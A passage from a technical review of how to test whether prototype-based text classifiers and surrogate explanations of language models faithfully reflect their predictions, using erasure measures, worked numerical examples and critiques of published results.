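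They also projected 24 proto-lm models onto smaller and larger parts of the training data. Accuracy generally dropped sharply when a model had many prototypes and few sentences to choose from. They attribute this to many prototypes sharing the same few sentences, but it would also be expected if larger gaps between prototypes and their sentences do more damage. Both may contribute, since a smaller pool increases both the gaps and the number of duplicates.

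Koulogeorge and colleagues report the best epoch of each training run and give no spread over repeated runs, so a difference of one or two percentage points may be noise. Some of their models also started with low accuracy. Proto-lm with RoBERTa-large classified 88.6 per cent of RTE cases correctly in Xie and colleagues' original experiments, but only 62.1 per cent in the 2025 comparison before any alignment. A method that does not reduce the accuracy of a poorly performing model might still reduce the accuracy of a good one.

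### Replacing one prototype at a time

A cleaner test uses one trained model and changes nothing but the prototypes. The tester encodes every displayed sentence with the frozen encoder, in the same way as an ordinary input. For each test text, the tester then replaces one prototype with its sentence's encoding, recomputes that prototype's score, and records the change in the gap between the predicted class and each rival:

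$$(s'_j - s_j)(w_{cj} - w_{kj})$$

Here *s′* is the score on the sentence and *s* is the score on the prototype. The encoder runs once per sentence and once per text, and the remaining steps are arithmetic. For each prototype, the test counts flips, which are texts whose predicted class changes.

In the running example, suppose the four sentences score as follows.

| Replaced prototype | Score on prototype | Score on sentence | Gap between the logits | Positive probability |
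|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 1.25 | 0.777 |
| A | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.05 | 0.741 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.622 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.721 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.85 | 0.701 |
| All four | | | −0.40 | 0.401 |

No single replacement changes the prediction, but replacing all four does, because every error weakens the positive class. Errors in opposite directions would cancel, and the joint replacement would look harmless even though each sentence misrepresented its prototype. The tester should therefore report the counts for both single and joint replacements. In a linear layer without normalisation, the changes to the gap add up, so the tester can calculate the joint result from the single replacements. In ProtoTEx with normalised distances, replacing one prototype also shifts the scores of the others, so the tester has to compute the joint result separately.

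Replacing prototypes one at a time also shows where a model's explanations fail. If three prototypes out of a thousand cause most of the flips, a designer can retrain or remove them. Counting flips only for the prototypes displayed with each text is closer to what readers care about, since a misleading sentence does no harm on texts where it never appears. But flip counts miss bad replacements that leave a confident prediction unchanged. The average change in the gap, as a share of what the original prototype contributed, includes those cases, and for B it is half.

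To measure how much performance is lost under the full method of Koulogeorge and colleagues, a tester needs four versions of the same trained model: the original, one with only the prototypes replaced, one with only the negative weights set to zero, and one with both changes. The version with only the prototypes replaced shows the effect of using the sentences in their place. The version with only the weights changed would show whether setting them to zero contributed to ProtoTEx's collapse on RTE.

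## Masking words in the input and in the prototype sentence

Some classifiers mark individual words or phrases as the reason for a match. Replacing a prototype with the encoding of its sentence tests only the sentence as a whole. Testing the marked words requires changing the text and running the encoder again. This takes much more computing time than the tests on the final layer, but the result can't be worked out in advance with simple arithmetic.

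### Marking words by removing them

Fanconi and colleagues find important words by repeatedly deleting the word whose removal most lowers the review's similarity to the top prototypes. They call the total drop after ten deletions the "full distance" and mark the smallest set of deleted words that accounts for at least 75 per cent of it.

Suppose a 20-word review has a similarity of 0.80 to a prototype. Deleting "tedious" lowers it to 0.60, deleting "clumsy" as well lowers it to 0.48, and deleting eight more words lowers it to 0.40. The first two deletions account for 0.32 of the total drop of 0.40, or 80 per cent, so the procedure marks "tedious" and "clumsy".

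The 75 per cent is a share of the fall in similarity, not of the original similarity. In this example, half of the similarity remains after all ten deletions, so the two marked words account for only 40 per cent of the original 0.80. Fanconi and colleagues acknowledge that their rule assumes deleting ten words can erase the similarity between any two sentences. They don't report how much similarity remained after ten deletions, which would show whether the assumption holds.

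Searching one word at a time can also miss words with similar meanings. If a review calls a film both "dull" and "boring", deleting either word may change little because the other is still there. The search could then use its ten deletions on less important words and mark neither. Trying every pair of words would avoid this but would take far longer. For a 20-word review, the one-word search already needs 20 encodings to choose the first word, 19 for the second and 155 for all ten. Fanconi and colleagues list the amount of computation as a limitation.

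They consider the similarity to the three prototypes that contribute most, though they don't state how they combine the three similarities. A separate experiment in their paper supports the choice of three. They deleted the top prototypes from a model with ten prototypes per class, and its accuracy on film reviews fell from 82.46 per cent to 80.16 after one deletion, 62.15 after two and 27.89 after three. (Their text gives 27.89 for two deletions, but their table lists it under three.) An accuracy of 27.89 per cent is much worse than guessing between two classes, because the deletions removed the support for the predicted class and left the evidence against it. The deletions must have changed at least 54.6 per cent of the predictions.

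Three prototypes would be a worse choice for some other models, because the words that match them explain less of the prediction. When Fanconi and colleagues left out the training term that keeps prototypes close to training texts, the model still classified 57.21 per cent of reviews correctly after they removed its top three prototypes.

### The test on film reviews

Fanconi and colleagues tested the marked words on Rotten Tomatoes reviews, short passages that the classifier labels positive or negative. They used a frozen BERT encoder and measured comprehensiveness and sufficiency with probabilities, as DeYoung and colleagues do. Their baseline was a network by Lei and colleagues (2016), in which one module selects words from the review and another classifies the review from those words. The ranges in brackets are 95 per cent confidence intervals.

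| | Prototype classifier | Word-selecting network |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness, in percentage points (higher is better) | 52.90 (51.79 to 54.12) | 19.12 (18.20 to 20.01) |
| Sufficiency, in percentage points (lower is better) | 2.63 (1.63 to 3.54) | 5.81 (5.07 to 6.58) |
| Accuracy, in per cent | 82.65 (80.98 to 84.33) | 73.84 (71.97 to 75.75) |

The prototype classifier did better on every measure, and none of the intervals overlap. The intervals come from resampling the test reviews 1,000 times, so they show that the result doesn't depend on which reviews were in the test set, but not how much the scores would vary if Fanconi and colleagues retrained the two networks.

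The comprehensiveness score alone is enough to conclude that the marked words mattered to this classifier. Deleting them lowered the predicted class's probability by 52.90 points on average. Since a probability can't exceed 1, the average after deletion was at most 0.471, and deleting the words reversed some predictions.

Fanconi and colleagues go further and conclude that only their method shows the full set of words behind a prediction. The same number is evidence against this. If the classifier used only the marked words, deleting them should leave it undecided, at about 0.5 in a two-class task with balanced classes. An average below 0.5 suggests that the remaining words often favoured the other class. One review they print praises a film's direction and cast, then mentions its predictable outcome. Deleting the praise from such a review leaves a complaint, which was also part of the input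 to the original prediction.

### Choosing and scoring words by the same operation

The procedure selects words whose deletion lowers the similarity to the top prototypes. Comprehensiveness measures how far the probability falls when the tester deletes those words. The two quantities are closely related in this model because the class weights are positive and the top three prototypes largely decide the prediction. The procedure therefore in effect searches for words whose deletion gives a high comprehensiveness score.

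The score is still informative because the search can fail. It deletes one word at a time and considers only three of the 20 prototypes, whereas a ranking of prototypes by contribution can't fail a deletion test on the logit. A high score shows that the search succeeded and that the classifier is sensitive to a few words. But searching by deletion gives the method an advantage on this test over methods that don't, such as the word-selecting network. The search may also find deletions that work mainly because they leave the encoder with unnatural text.

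The sufficiency score is better evidence because the procedure that marks the words never tests the classifier on those words alone. A loss of only 2.63 points means the words found by deletion were also nearly enough to reproduce the prediction.

The strength of this result depends on how many words the procedure marked, which Fanconi and colleagues don't report. The four reviews they print as examples have between 16 and 22 words, so ten deletions remove about half of a review that length. A sufficiency of 2.63 is a strong result if the procedure marked two or three words, but if it marked eight or nine, the rationale was almost half the review, and nearly any other half might have scored as well. Longer rationales tend to improve both scores, so a fair comparison of two methods requires giving them the same number of words. Testing the same number of randomly chosen words would show how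 much of the 52.90 points comes from choosing the right ones, but the paper doesn't include this control.

### A baseline with a different classifier

Comprehensiveness also depends on the classifier's initial confidence. If a classifier gives its predicted class an average probability of 0.70, removing all its evidence will lower that to about 0.50, for a score of 20 points. A classifier that starts at 0.98 would score about 48. The baseline's 19.12 could therefore mean that it selected poor words, or that it selected good ones but had low confidence from the start. Its lower accuracy makes the second explanation more likely, but the paper doesn't give the average probabilities needed to decide.

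The baseline's sufficiency score is also hard to interpret. In a network of this kind, the classifying module reads only the selected words, so giving it the same words again should reproduce the prediction exactly, with a sufficiency of 0. The reported 5.81 must come from a different setup. Perhaps the selecting module ran again on its own selection, or the classifying module read the whole review. Fanconi and colleagues don't specify the setup, which would affect both of the baseline's scores.

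They also cite an objection by Jacovi and Goldberg to networks that select words before classifying. The selecting module can determine the label and pass on words that signal it, in which case the words don't reflect real reasoning. A method can therefore be more faithful than such a network and still not be very faithful.

Fanconi and colleagues chose this baseline because the earlier prototype model by Friedrich and colleagues doesn't extract individual words from an input. But they didn't need another model, because LIME can mark words for any classifier, including theirs. Running LIME and the deletion search on the same prototype classifier, with equal numbers of marked words, would have removed the differences in accuracy, confidence and architecture from the comparison.

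### The missing test of the prototype sentence

Fanconi and colleagues use the same search to mark words in the prototype's sentence, deleting words from it and measuring how much its similarity to the review falls. The marks on one sentence can therefore change from review to review. In their examples, the sentence beginning "Plodding, poorly written, murky and weakly acted" explains two different negative reviews. The scores cover only the words in the reviews, so the marks in the prototype sentences are untested.

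Testing them requires four steps.

1. Delete the marked words from the prototype's sentence.
2. Encode the shortened sentence with the same frozen encoder.
3. Put the new vector in place of the prototype, for this review only, and leave the class weights alone.
4. Recompute the similarity score, the logits and the probability.

The matching sufficiency test repeats steps 2 to 4 with only the marked words kept. In the running example, suppose prototype B is projected and the shortened sentences get the following scores.

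| What represents prototype B | Similarity score | Gap between the logits | Positive probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole sentence | 0.60 | 1.250 | 0.777 |
| The sentence without the marked words | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.593 |
| The marked words alone | 0.55 | 1.125 | 0.755 |
| Nothing (B deleted) | 0 | −0.250 | 0.438 |

Deleting the marked words removes 0.875 of the 1.50 that B added to the gap, or 58 per cent. The marked words alone preserve most of B's effect, so a reader could treat them as a fair summary of what the sentence contributed.

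This test would have required almost no extra computation. While searching for the words to mark, the procedure already encodes the sentence with one word missing, then two, and so on. If the marked words are the first few it deleted, the vector needed in step 3 already exists. Only the sufficiency test needs a new encoding.

The test would be circular in the same way as the test on the reviews, since the search picked the marked words because deleting them lowers the similarity. A tester can get around this because a prototype sentence explains more than one review. The tester can delete the words marked for one review, then measure how much the sentence's similarity falls to that review and to another for which the procedure marked different words. If the marks describe particular matches, the similarity to the first review should fall more. If it falls equally for both, the marked words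 are probably the ones that affect the sentence's encoding most, whatever the review.

A reader who sees marked words in both texts may also assume that they matched each other, for example that "clumsy" in the review matched "poorly written" in the prototype sentence. Testing this requires deleting the marked words from both texts at once. Suppose the similarity is 0.60 and deleting the marked words from either text alone lowers it to 0.30. If the two sets of words matched each other, deleting both should leave the similarity near 0.30, because once one set is gone, the other has nothing left to match. If each set matched something else, deleting both should lower the similarity further. Real results would probably fall between these two cases because the encoder mixes words together.

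### Why the prototype must be projected

The test on the prototype sentence works for Fanconi and colleagues' model because they project its prototypes and never change the encoder. The unaltered sentence therefore gives exactly the original prediction, so any change after deleting words comes from those words.

In a model without projection, deleting words from the displayed sentence changes nothing, because the model doesn't use the sentence. To get an effect, the tester has to move the prototype, and there is more than one way to do that.

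In the replacement example from the previous section, the review scored 0.6 on prototype B and 0.3 on the encoding of B's sentence. Suppose it scores 0.15 on the encoding of that sentence without its marked words. Replacing the prototype with the encoding of the shortened sentence lowers the score by 0.45, but 0.30 of the drop comes from swapping the prototype vector for the encoded sentence, and 0.15 comes from removing the words. A tester who attributed the whole drop to the words would overstate their effect threefold.

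The tester could instead measure the change from 0.3 to 0.15, starting from the whole sentence's encoding. That isolates the effect of the words, but in a model where the sentence has already replaced the prototype. That model gave the review a positive probability of 0.622, whereas the model being explained gave 0.777. A third option is to shift the original prototype by the difference between the two sentence encodings, which would generally give a different answer again. None of the three is clearly right, because an unprojected prototype doesn't consist of words.

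### Masking highlighted words in clinical notes

ProtoPatient highlights the words with the highest attention weights instead of using deletion to choose them. Van Aken, Papaioannou and colleagues (2022), in *This Patient Looks Like That Patient*, trained it on hospital admission notes to predict which of 1,266 diagnoses a patient would have at discharge. For each diagnosis, the model gives every token an attention weight, adds up the weighted token vectors, and measures the distance between the sum and the prototype for that diagnosis.

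To test the highlights, van Aken and colleagues used a benchmark by Atanasova and colleagues (2020). They masked the 10 per cent of tokens with the highest weights, then 20 per cent, and so on up to 100. At each step they measured the model's ROC AUC, which is the chance that it ranks a random patient with the diagnosis above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The final score is the area under the curve of ROC AUC against the percentage of tokens masked, and a lower score means that performance fell faster. The test takes a lot of computing time, so they ran it on only three diagnoses: sepsis, intracerebral haemorrhage and pneumonia.

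ProtoPatient scored lower on all three diagnoses than all four methods it was compared with: LIME, occlusion (which also removes parts of the input) and two gradient-based methods. Van Aken and colleagues show the scores in a chart without giving the numbers, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. They take the result as proof that ProtoPatient's highlights are more faithful than explanations constructed afterwards.

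The comparison doesn't support a conclusion that strong, because the four other methods explained a different model, PubMedBERT with an ordinary classification layer. ProtoPatient's lower scores could mean that its highlights are better, or that it handles masked text worse regardless of which words are masked. The result is a little more convincing because ProtoPatient started with a higher ROC AUC across all diagnoses, 86.93 per cent against 83.48 for PubMedBERT, and so had to drop further to reach a lower score. Separating the two explanations would still require applying LIME and the other methods to ProtoPatient itself.

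The score also covers much more text than a doctor would see highlighted. The models read up to 512 tokens of each note, so even the first step can mask 51 tokens, and half of the steps mask 60 per cent or more. An explanation concerns the prediction for one patient, but ROC AUC measures how well the model still ranks patients. Masking could change many individual predictions and barely affect the ranking.

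Van Aken and colleagues attribute ProtoPatient's result to its structure, because the model bases its decisions directly on the highlighted parts. Strictly, this is true of positions in the note rather than words, because the encoder mixes information from the whole note into each token's vector before the attention weights apply. A high weight on "hypotension" means that the vector at that position mattered, but some of the information in it may come from neighbouring words. Setting the weight to zero would therefore test only the position. The benchmark instead masks the word in the note, which tests the highlighted word itself, and the model's structure doesn't guarantee the result of that test.

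Two doctors also rated the highlights for 203 diagnoses in 20 patient letters.

| Model's prediction | Diagnoses | Highlights mostly relevant | Partially relevant | Hardly relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly predicted | 88 | 78 (89%) | 3 | 7 |
| Wrongly predicted | 71 | 50 (70%) | 12 | 9 |
| Missed | 44 | 22 (50%) | 10 | 12 |

These ratings measure plausibility. The model usually highlighted medically sensible words even for diagnoses that the patient didn't have, which makes its wrong predictions more persuasive. Irrelevant highlights were often stop words (such as "the" and "of") or punctuation. These are no use to a doctor but could still be faithful if the model relied on them.

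ProtoPatient also shows the most relevant parts of the note from the most similar past patient. That note is the training example nearest to the prototype, but the model doesn't project its prototypes onto training examples, so the prototype-sentence test would have no clear starting point.

### Classifiers that compare only part of the text

*ProtoLens* (Wei and Zhu, 2025) builds word selection into the classifier. It splits a text into short runs of words, usually five, and compares each run with each prototype. For each prototype, a small network uses these similarities to choose where a span begins and ends. The model then encodes only that span and compares it with the prototype. A logistic regression turns the resulting similarity scores into a prediction.

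A sufficiency test may still be needed with this design, even though words outside the spans never reach the final comparison, because an explanation displays only some of the spans. The best ProtoLens model for film reviews had 40 prototypes, while the published explanations show three. Deleting everything outside those three spans could therefore change the prediction considerably.

The displayed spans can also differ greatly in importance. In one positive review, three spans have similarity scores of 0.708, 0.549 and 0.730 and class weights of 0.985, 0.247 and 0.931. Multiplying each score by its weight gives contributions of 0.70, 0.14 and 0.68. Removing the second span, about a crime comedy being funny, would probably have little effect on the prediction, although readers see it beside the other two as a reason for it.

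Wei and Zhu report no erasure results for their spans. They give accuracy on seven datasets, examples of explanations, and an ablation study that trains the model without some of its components. In that study, accuracy on film reviews fell from 0.903 to 0.886 without the mechanism that keeps prototypes close to training sentences. This shows that the mechanism helps the classifier, but not whether the marked spans produced any particular prediction.

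The result of the missing test would depend on whether the model chooses its spans again after one is deleted. If it does, it will pick the next best passage for that prototype, and the score may hardly change. This test shows whether the text contains other support. If the other spans stay fixed, the deletion measures how much the prediction depended on the deleted words, which shows whether the model used the passage it marked.

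The test on prototype sentences can't be done exactly in ProtoLens. Training gradually pulls each prototype towards the average embedding of three training sentences, but the rest of training also moves the prototypes, so most will only be near that average. If a prototype were exactly the average, a tester could delete the marked words from all three sentences, encode them again and take the new average.

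*ProtoSiTex* (Nareti, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) marks whole clauses. Its model splits each sentence at commas and semicolons and links every clause to its nearest prototype. A language model describes each prototype by summarizing the training clauses closest to it. A text can have several labels, so a hotel review might receive one for the hotel's view and another for its staff.

Nareti and colleagues describe ProtoSiTex's explanations as faithful, but their article contains no erasure results. It reports classification scores and examples, and refers readers to a supplementary file for a measure called fidelity. On hotel reviews, ProtoSiTex has a macro F1 score (a measure of accuracy averaged over the labels) of 87.22, nearly matching the 87.23 of an ordinary RoBERTa-Large classifier, but this is evidence only that it classifies well.

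The architecture gives some reason to doubt that the linked clauses account for the predicted labels. An attention layer lets every prototype draw on all the clauses in a review, not just those linked to it, and the model predicts labels from the resulting mixtures. In one published example, the model classified a review wrongly, although Nareti and colleagues judge the prototypes, explanations and linked classes to be correct. This should not have happened if the explanation described the whole computation.

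Reviews with several labels allow a more specific test than film reviews do. In "The view was breathtaking, but the staff was rude", deleting the second clause should remove the label for staff and leave the label for the view. If the scores for both labels drop, the deletion has damaged the input generally, and if neither drops, the clause wasn't needed for the staff label.

This test could be misleading for ProtoSiTex because the model sums a label's scores over all sentences and caps the total at 1. If three sentences each score 0.6 for staff, the total of 1.8 becomes 1. Deleting one sentence leaves 1.2, which also becomes 1, so comprehensiveness is zero even though that sentence supplied a third of the evidence. The tester should therefore compare the totals before the cap, 1.8 and 1.2.

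Nareti and colleagues also had ten people mark the phrases responsible for each label in 3,002 hotel reviews, with strong agreement between annotators (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement). They call these marks the ground truth for evaluating explanations. The marks show why a person would assign the label, so comparing them with the model's clauses measures plausibility, not faithfulness. A tester could still use them to choose what to delete. If the classifier still assigns the staff label after every phrase marked for staff is deleted, it is using something else in the review, and the tester can check whether the clauses in its explanation show what that is.

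## Deleting sentences when a prototype model explains another model

Prototype models can also explain classifiers that have no prototypes. In *Making Sense of LLM Decisions*, Wei, Fazli and Zhu (2026) train a prototype model (the surrogate) to copy the classifications of a large language model (the target), and present the surrogate's reasons as the target's. To test their method, ProtoSurE, they delete the sentences that the surrogate ranks highest and run the target on the remaining text, without removing any prototypes.

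### How ProtoSurE ranks sentences

ProtoSurE splits a text into sentences, encodes each one and compares it with every prototype by cosine similarity. A linear layer gives each sentence its own logits, and the logits for the whole text are their sum.

An earlier version of the paper, *Learning to Explain* (Wei, Fazli and Zhu, 2025), illustrates this with a hotel review. One sentence praises the spotless room, another praises the front desk, and a third says the pastries were cold but the coffee was good. The sentences match prototypes for cleanliness, service and breakfast, and contribute 0.87, 0.70 and 0.45 to the positive logit, so the surrogate ranks the room sentence first.

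The surrogate is trained on the target model's outputs, so it needs no human labels. Its prototypes start as the centres of clusters of training sentences, and training then adjusts them without constraint. Each prototype is displayed as the nearest training sentence, which only approximates the prototype's vector, as in proto-lm.

ProtoSurE also uses information from inside the target, scoring every token with a relevancy map, an existing explanation method that follows gradients back through the target's attention layers. ProtoSurE scales these scores to add up to 1 within each sentence and adds them to the attention scores in its own encoder. A token with half of its sentence's total then gets 1.65 times as much attention, relative to a token with a score of zero, as it would without the map.

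### Seven measures on one review

Suppose the target gives the hotel review these invented probabilities of being positive.

| Sentences left in the review | Probability of positive |
|---|---|
| Room, staff and breakfast | 0.95 |
| Staff and breakfast | 0.90 |
| Room and breakfast | 0.60 |
| Room and staff | 0.93 |
| Room | 0.80 |
| Breakfast | 0.45 |
| None | 0.50 |

Wei and colleagues use seven measures. The last column shows how the surrogate's ranking (room, staff, breakfast) would score on this review.

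| Measure | Meaning | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Share of texts to which the surrogate and the target give the same label | Same label |
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Average drop in probability after deleting the top 0, 1, 2 and 3 sentences | 0.25 |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | Average drop in probability when only the top 0, 1, 2 and 3 sentences remain | 0.155 |
| Decision flip fraction (lower is better) | Share of sentences deleted, from the top down, before the label changes | 0.67 |
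| Top-sentence flips (higher is better) | Share of texts whose label changes after deleting only the top sentence | No flip |
| Deletion rank correlation (higher is better) | How well the ranking matches the drops from deleting each sentence separately | 0.5 |
| Insertion rank correlation (higher is better) | How steadily the probability rises as sentences return, least important first | 0.8 |

The formula for sufficiency in the 2025 version subtracts the average from 1. That must be a mistake, because lower scores would then be worse.

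Insertion rank correlation is a poor guide to the quality of a ranking. If the surrogate had ranked the sentences in the opposite order, with the breakfast sentence as the main reason for a positive label, the probability would have risen from 0.50 to 0.80, 0.93 and 0.95 as the sentences were added back. The correlation would have been 1, even though the least influential sentence came first, because it is 1 for any order in which each added sentence raises the probability.

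In short texts, comprehensiveness and sufficiency also separate rankings less than they might. Every ranking gives the same result when no sentences or all sentences are deleted, so only two of the four terms in each average depend on the order of these three sentences.

### Results on four language models

Wei and colleagues tested ProtoSurE on film reviews, hotel reviews, DBPedia encyclopedia entries and consumer complaints. The surrogate predicted the same label as the target model on 89.6 per cent of texts on average, across Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Agreement ranged from 70.2 per cent for Llama-3.2-3B on DBPedia to 98.7 per cent for Mistral-7B on hotel reviews. When the labels differ, ProtoSurE explains a label that the target did not predict.

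High agreement between two classifiers is weak evidence that they reach their labels in the same way. If each labels 95 per cent of reviews correctly, they must agree on at least 90 per cent of them, even if they work very differently.

The main comparison covers three of the targets and excludes Mistral-7B. The baselines score individual tokens, and Wei and colleagues average those scores within each sentence. Integrated gradients adds up the effect of each token as the input changes from blank to the real text, while occlusion masks tokens one at a time. The other two baselines, SHAP and DeepLIFT, had worse averages on every measure. The last column shows how many of the 12 target-dataset combinations had at least one baseline that beat ProtoSurE.

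| Measure | ProtoSurE | Best baseline average | Baseline better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.192 | 0.138 (integrated gradients) | 0 |
| Sufficiency | 0.130 | 0.151 (integrated gradients, occlusion) | 4 |
| Decision flip fraction | 0.700 | 0.722 (integrated gradients) | 1 |
| Top-sentence flips | 0.165 | 0.132 (integrated gradients) | 3 |
| Deletion rank correlation | 0.100 | 0.092 (occlusion) | 6 |
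| Insertion rank correlation | 0.335 | 0.327 (integrated gradients) | 7 |

ProtoSurE has the best average on every measure, and its lead in comprehensiveness is consistent. The 12 results summarized as 0.192 actually average 0.175, but that is still well above 0.138. The evidence supports the claim that ProtoSurE ranks sentences better than these token-based methods.

Some of the other leads are small. A difference of 0.022 in the flip fraction is about a fifth of a sentence in a ten-sentence review. On the insertion correlation, ProtoSurE lost to a baseline more often than it won. On sufficiency, where lower is better, SHAP beat ProtoSurE on film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B (0.205 against 0.214), and the 2025 version shows a baseline ahead on all four datasets with Mistral-7B. On film reviews with that model, occlusion scored 0.095 and ProtoSurE 0.152.

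Some results also changed more between the two versions than they differed between methods. ProtoSurE's comprehensiveness on DBPedia with Llama-3.1-8B fell from 0.271 in the 2025 version to 0.191 in the 2026 version, where integrated gradients scored 0.188.

A deletion correlation of 0.100 is low in absolute terms. A tester could get a correlation of 1 by deleting each sentence in turn and ranking the sentences by the resulting drop, because that is what the measure checks. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses this method as a baseline for explaining how language models use documents. The method needs one run of the model per sentence, which takes a lot of compute for long documents but little for a hotel review. The occlusion baseline for ProtoSurE isn't equivalent, because the average effect of masking single tokens isn't the effect of deleting the sentence.

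ContextCite is a linear surrogate model. It removes random sets of sentences, records how the probability of the explained model's response changes, and fits the surrogate to the results. In one example, 32 random deletions were enough to fit a surrogate for 98 sentences. ProtoSurE learns only from complete texts, so it has to extrapolate to predict the effect of a deletion. Comparing the two would show how much accuracy ProtoSurE loses by not running deletions.

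### Near-zero effects on GPT-4o-mini

Wei and colleagues also tested ProtoSurE on hotel reviews with GPT-4o-mini, a closed OpenAI model. One baseline was the model's own account of which parts of the text mattered, a method from *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* (Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues, 2023).

| Measure | SHAP | Occlusion | Model's own account | ProtoSurE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
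| Comprehensiveness | −0.020 | −0.018 | 0.004 | 0.005 |
| Sufficiency | 0.026 | 0.002 | 0.017 | 0.001 |
| Decision flip fraction | 0.758 | 0.784 | 0.769 | 0.749 |
| Top-sentence flips | 0.188 | 0.163 | 0.142 | 0.197 |
| Deletion rank correlation | −0.307 | −0.368 | −0.289 | −0.239 |

ProtoSurE scores best on every measure, but the difference between a comprehensiveness of 0.005 and 0.004 is not meaningful. All the deletion correlations are negative, so deleting sentences that an explanation ranked higher tended to have less effect. A random ranking would have an average correlation of about zero, which is better than the result for any of the four methods.

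The comprehensiveness scores are also hard to reconcile with the flips. If GPT-4o-mini had given its original labels probabilities near 1, a one-sentence deletion that flipped 19.7 per cent of those labels would have lowered their average probability by nearly 0.1. Either the model was often nearly undecided, or the scores behind comprehensiveness were not ordinary probabilities.

Deletion measures had already worked poorly on a chat model. Huang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to classify 100 sentences from film reviews and state its confidence, which it tended to round to values such as 0.8 or 0.9. Deleting a single word left the stated confidence unchanged for 82.6 per cent of words with one prompt and 54.5 per cent with another. Deletion rank correlations were between −0.03 and 0.02 for every explanation method, compared with about 0.5 for a fine-tuned RoBERTa classifier. Huang and colleagues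 conclude that the measures may be too weak to distinguish good explanations from bad ones on such models.

### The scores do not depend on which prototypes the surrogate has

Even a perfect sentence ranking would not show that the target uses anything like the prototypes. In ProtoSurE's linear version, the logit of class *c* for a sentence with encoding *h* is, apart from any bias,

$$\sum_k w_{ck}\,\frac{h \cdot p_k}{|h|\,|p_k|} = \frac{h}{|h|} \cdot u_c \qquad\text{where}\qquad u_c = \sum_k w_{ck}\,\frac{p_k}{|p_k|}$$

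The prototypes therefore combine into one vector *u* per class. If the encoder is unchanged, any other prototypes and weights that add up to the same vectors give every sentence the same logits, and so the same ranking and the same score on all seven measures.

Suppose the prototypes for cleanliness and service are at right angles and each has a weight of 0.80 to the positive class and 0 to the negative class. A single prototype halfway between them, with a weight of 1.13, would produce identical predictions. A reader would see one sentence instead of two, and deleting sentences could not show which version was the better explanation.

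This also complicates the results on the number of prototypes. Wei and colleagues varied it from 10 to 4,000 for Llama-3.1-8B on DBPedia and the consumer complaints. With more prototypes, comprehensiveness rose and the flip fraction fell, while sufficiency stayed about the same or fell slightly. Top-sentence flips and the deletion correlation improved mostly up to 1,000 prototypes. Wei and colleagues suggest that more prototypes represent finer concepts. But both tasks have four classes, and four trainable prototypes are enough to produce any four class vectors. Additional prototypes can make training easier, but they don't let the final layer express anything new.

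The token scores are another reason for caution, because they put information about the target's computation into the surrogate before the test. They raised agreement by only 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points, but Wei and colleagues don't report how they affected the deletion measures or include the relevancy map as a baseline. Scaling the scores within each sentence removes the totals that would rank one sentence above another, so the map doesn't directly supply the ranking. A fair test would still include the map alone and a surrogate without it. A plain linear classifier trained on the same sentence encodings and labels would show whether the prototypes contribute anything to the ranking.

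### Testing a prototype's theme on the target

A more relevant test would check whether the target model responds to the themes that the prototypes represent. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck et al., 2022) offers an example. Crowdworkers edited 2,299 restaurant reviews so that the food, service, ambience or noise was described as better or worse, or not mentioned, for a total of 15,089 texts including the originals. *CEBaB* then ran a classifier on each original and its edited version, and scored explanation methods by how well they predicted the change in its output.

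For ProtoSurE, the test could work as follows.

1. Choose a prototype, such as the one for service, and collect a few hundred reviews in which it contributes varying amounts.
2. Remove everything about service from each review and leave the rest alone.
3. Use the prototype's total contribution to the gap between the logits, summed over all sentences, as the predicted change.
4. Run the target on both versions, measure the change in its log-odds, and compare it with the prediction.

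In step 3, the prediction has to come from the one prototype. If the tester instead ran the surrogate on the shortened review, the predicted change would depend only on the class vectors, and equivalent sets of prototypes would all pass or all fail. Deleting the prototype from the surrogate would give the same number as step 3, but that number provides no information about the target until step 4.

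The surrogate's logits have a different scale from the target's, so the order of the effects is easier to compare than their size. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) proposes order-faithfulness, which is roughly the share of pairs of changes that an explanation puts in the right order. Suppose the surrogate predicts average effects of 0.87 for cleanliness, 0.70 for service and 0.45 for breakfast, and the target's log-odds fall by 0.3, 1.4 and 0.2. The surrogate orders two of the three pairs correctly but wrongly puts cleanliness above service.

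The test needs a simple baseline, because simple methods often outperform elaborate ones. In experiments by Abraham and colleagues, the best method overall found another real review with the desired combination of opinions and used the classifier's output on that review. Only two other methods matched the best result on any measure, and one of them was a surrogate that predicted the classifier's outputs from the opinions in each review. ProtoSurE's prototypes should at least predict changes in the target model's output better than the number of deleted positive and negative sentences does.

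Language models may also respond to changes in a text too weakly for a small test to detect. Toker and colleagues generated pairs of texts that differed in one attribute and in whatever that attribute influenced. In simulated interviews about workplace violence, changing a nurse's age moved GPT-4o's predictions by 0.300 on average and a fine-tuned Qwen model's by 1.045, while the true effect in the simulation was 1.154. The best explanation method reached an order-faithfulness of 0.88 for a fine-tuned DeBERTa classifier but only 0.70 for GPT-4o, on a measure where guessing would give about 0.5. A tester should therefore first confirm that removing a theme changes the target's output, since a prototype can't be credited with predicting a change that is mostly noise.

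## Controls that separate real effects from artefacts

A removal test can understate a prototype's importance when a near copy supplies the same evidence. It can also make unimportant words look important when the encoder handles any damaged text badly. A tester can usually expose these artefacts by repeating the test on a comparison set, such as randomly chosen prototypes or words.

### Near copies of a prototype

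Suppose training had split prototype B in the running example into ten copies, each with B's similarity of 0.6 and a tenth of its class weights. Every prediction would stay the same, but each copy would add only 0.15 to the gap between the logits, where B added 1.50. Deleting one copy lowers the positive probability from 0.777 to 0.750. If the copies are deleted cumulatively, the predicted class changes only at the ninth, and deleting all ten lowers the probability to 0.438, as deleting B did. A tester who deleted each prototype separately would therefore conclude that A matters most and that the ten copies hardly matter.

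Copies of a prototype can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. If each copy had enough weight to appear in the explanation, a reader might count several nearly identical sentences as independent reasons.

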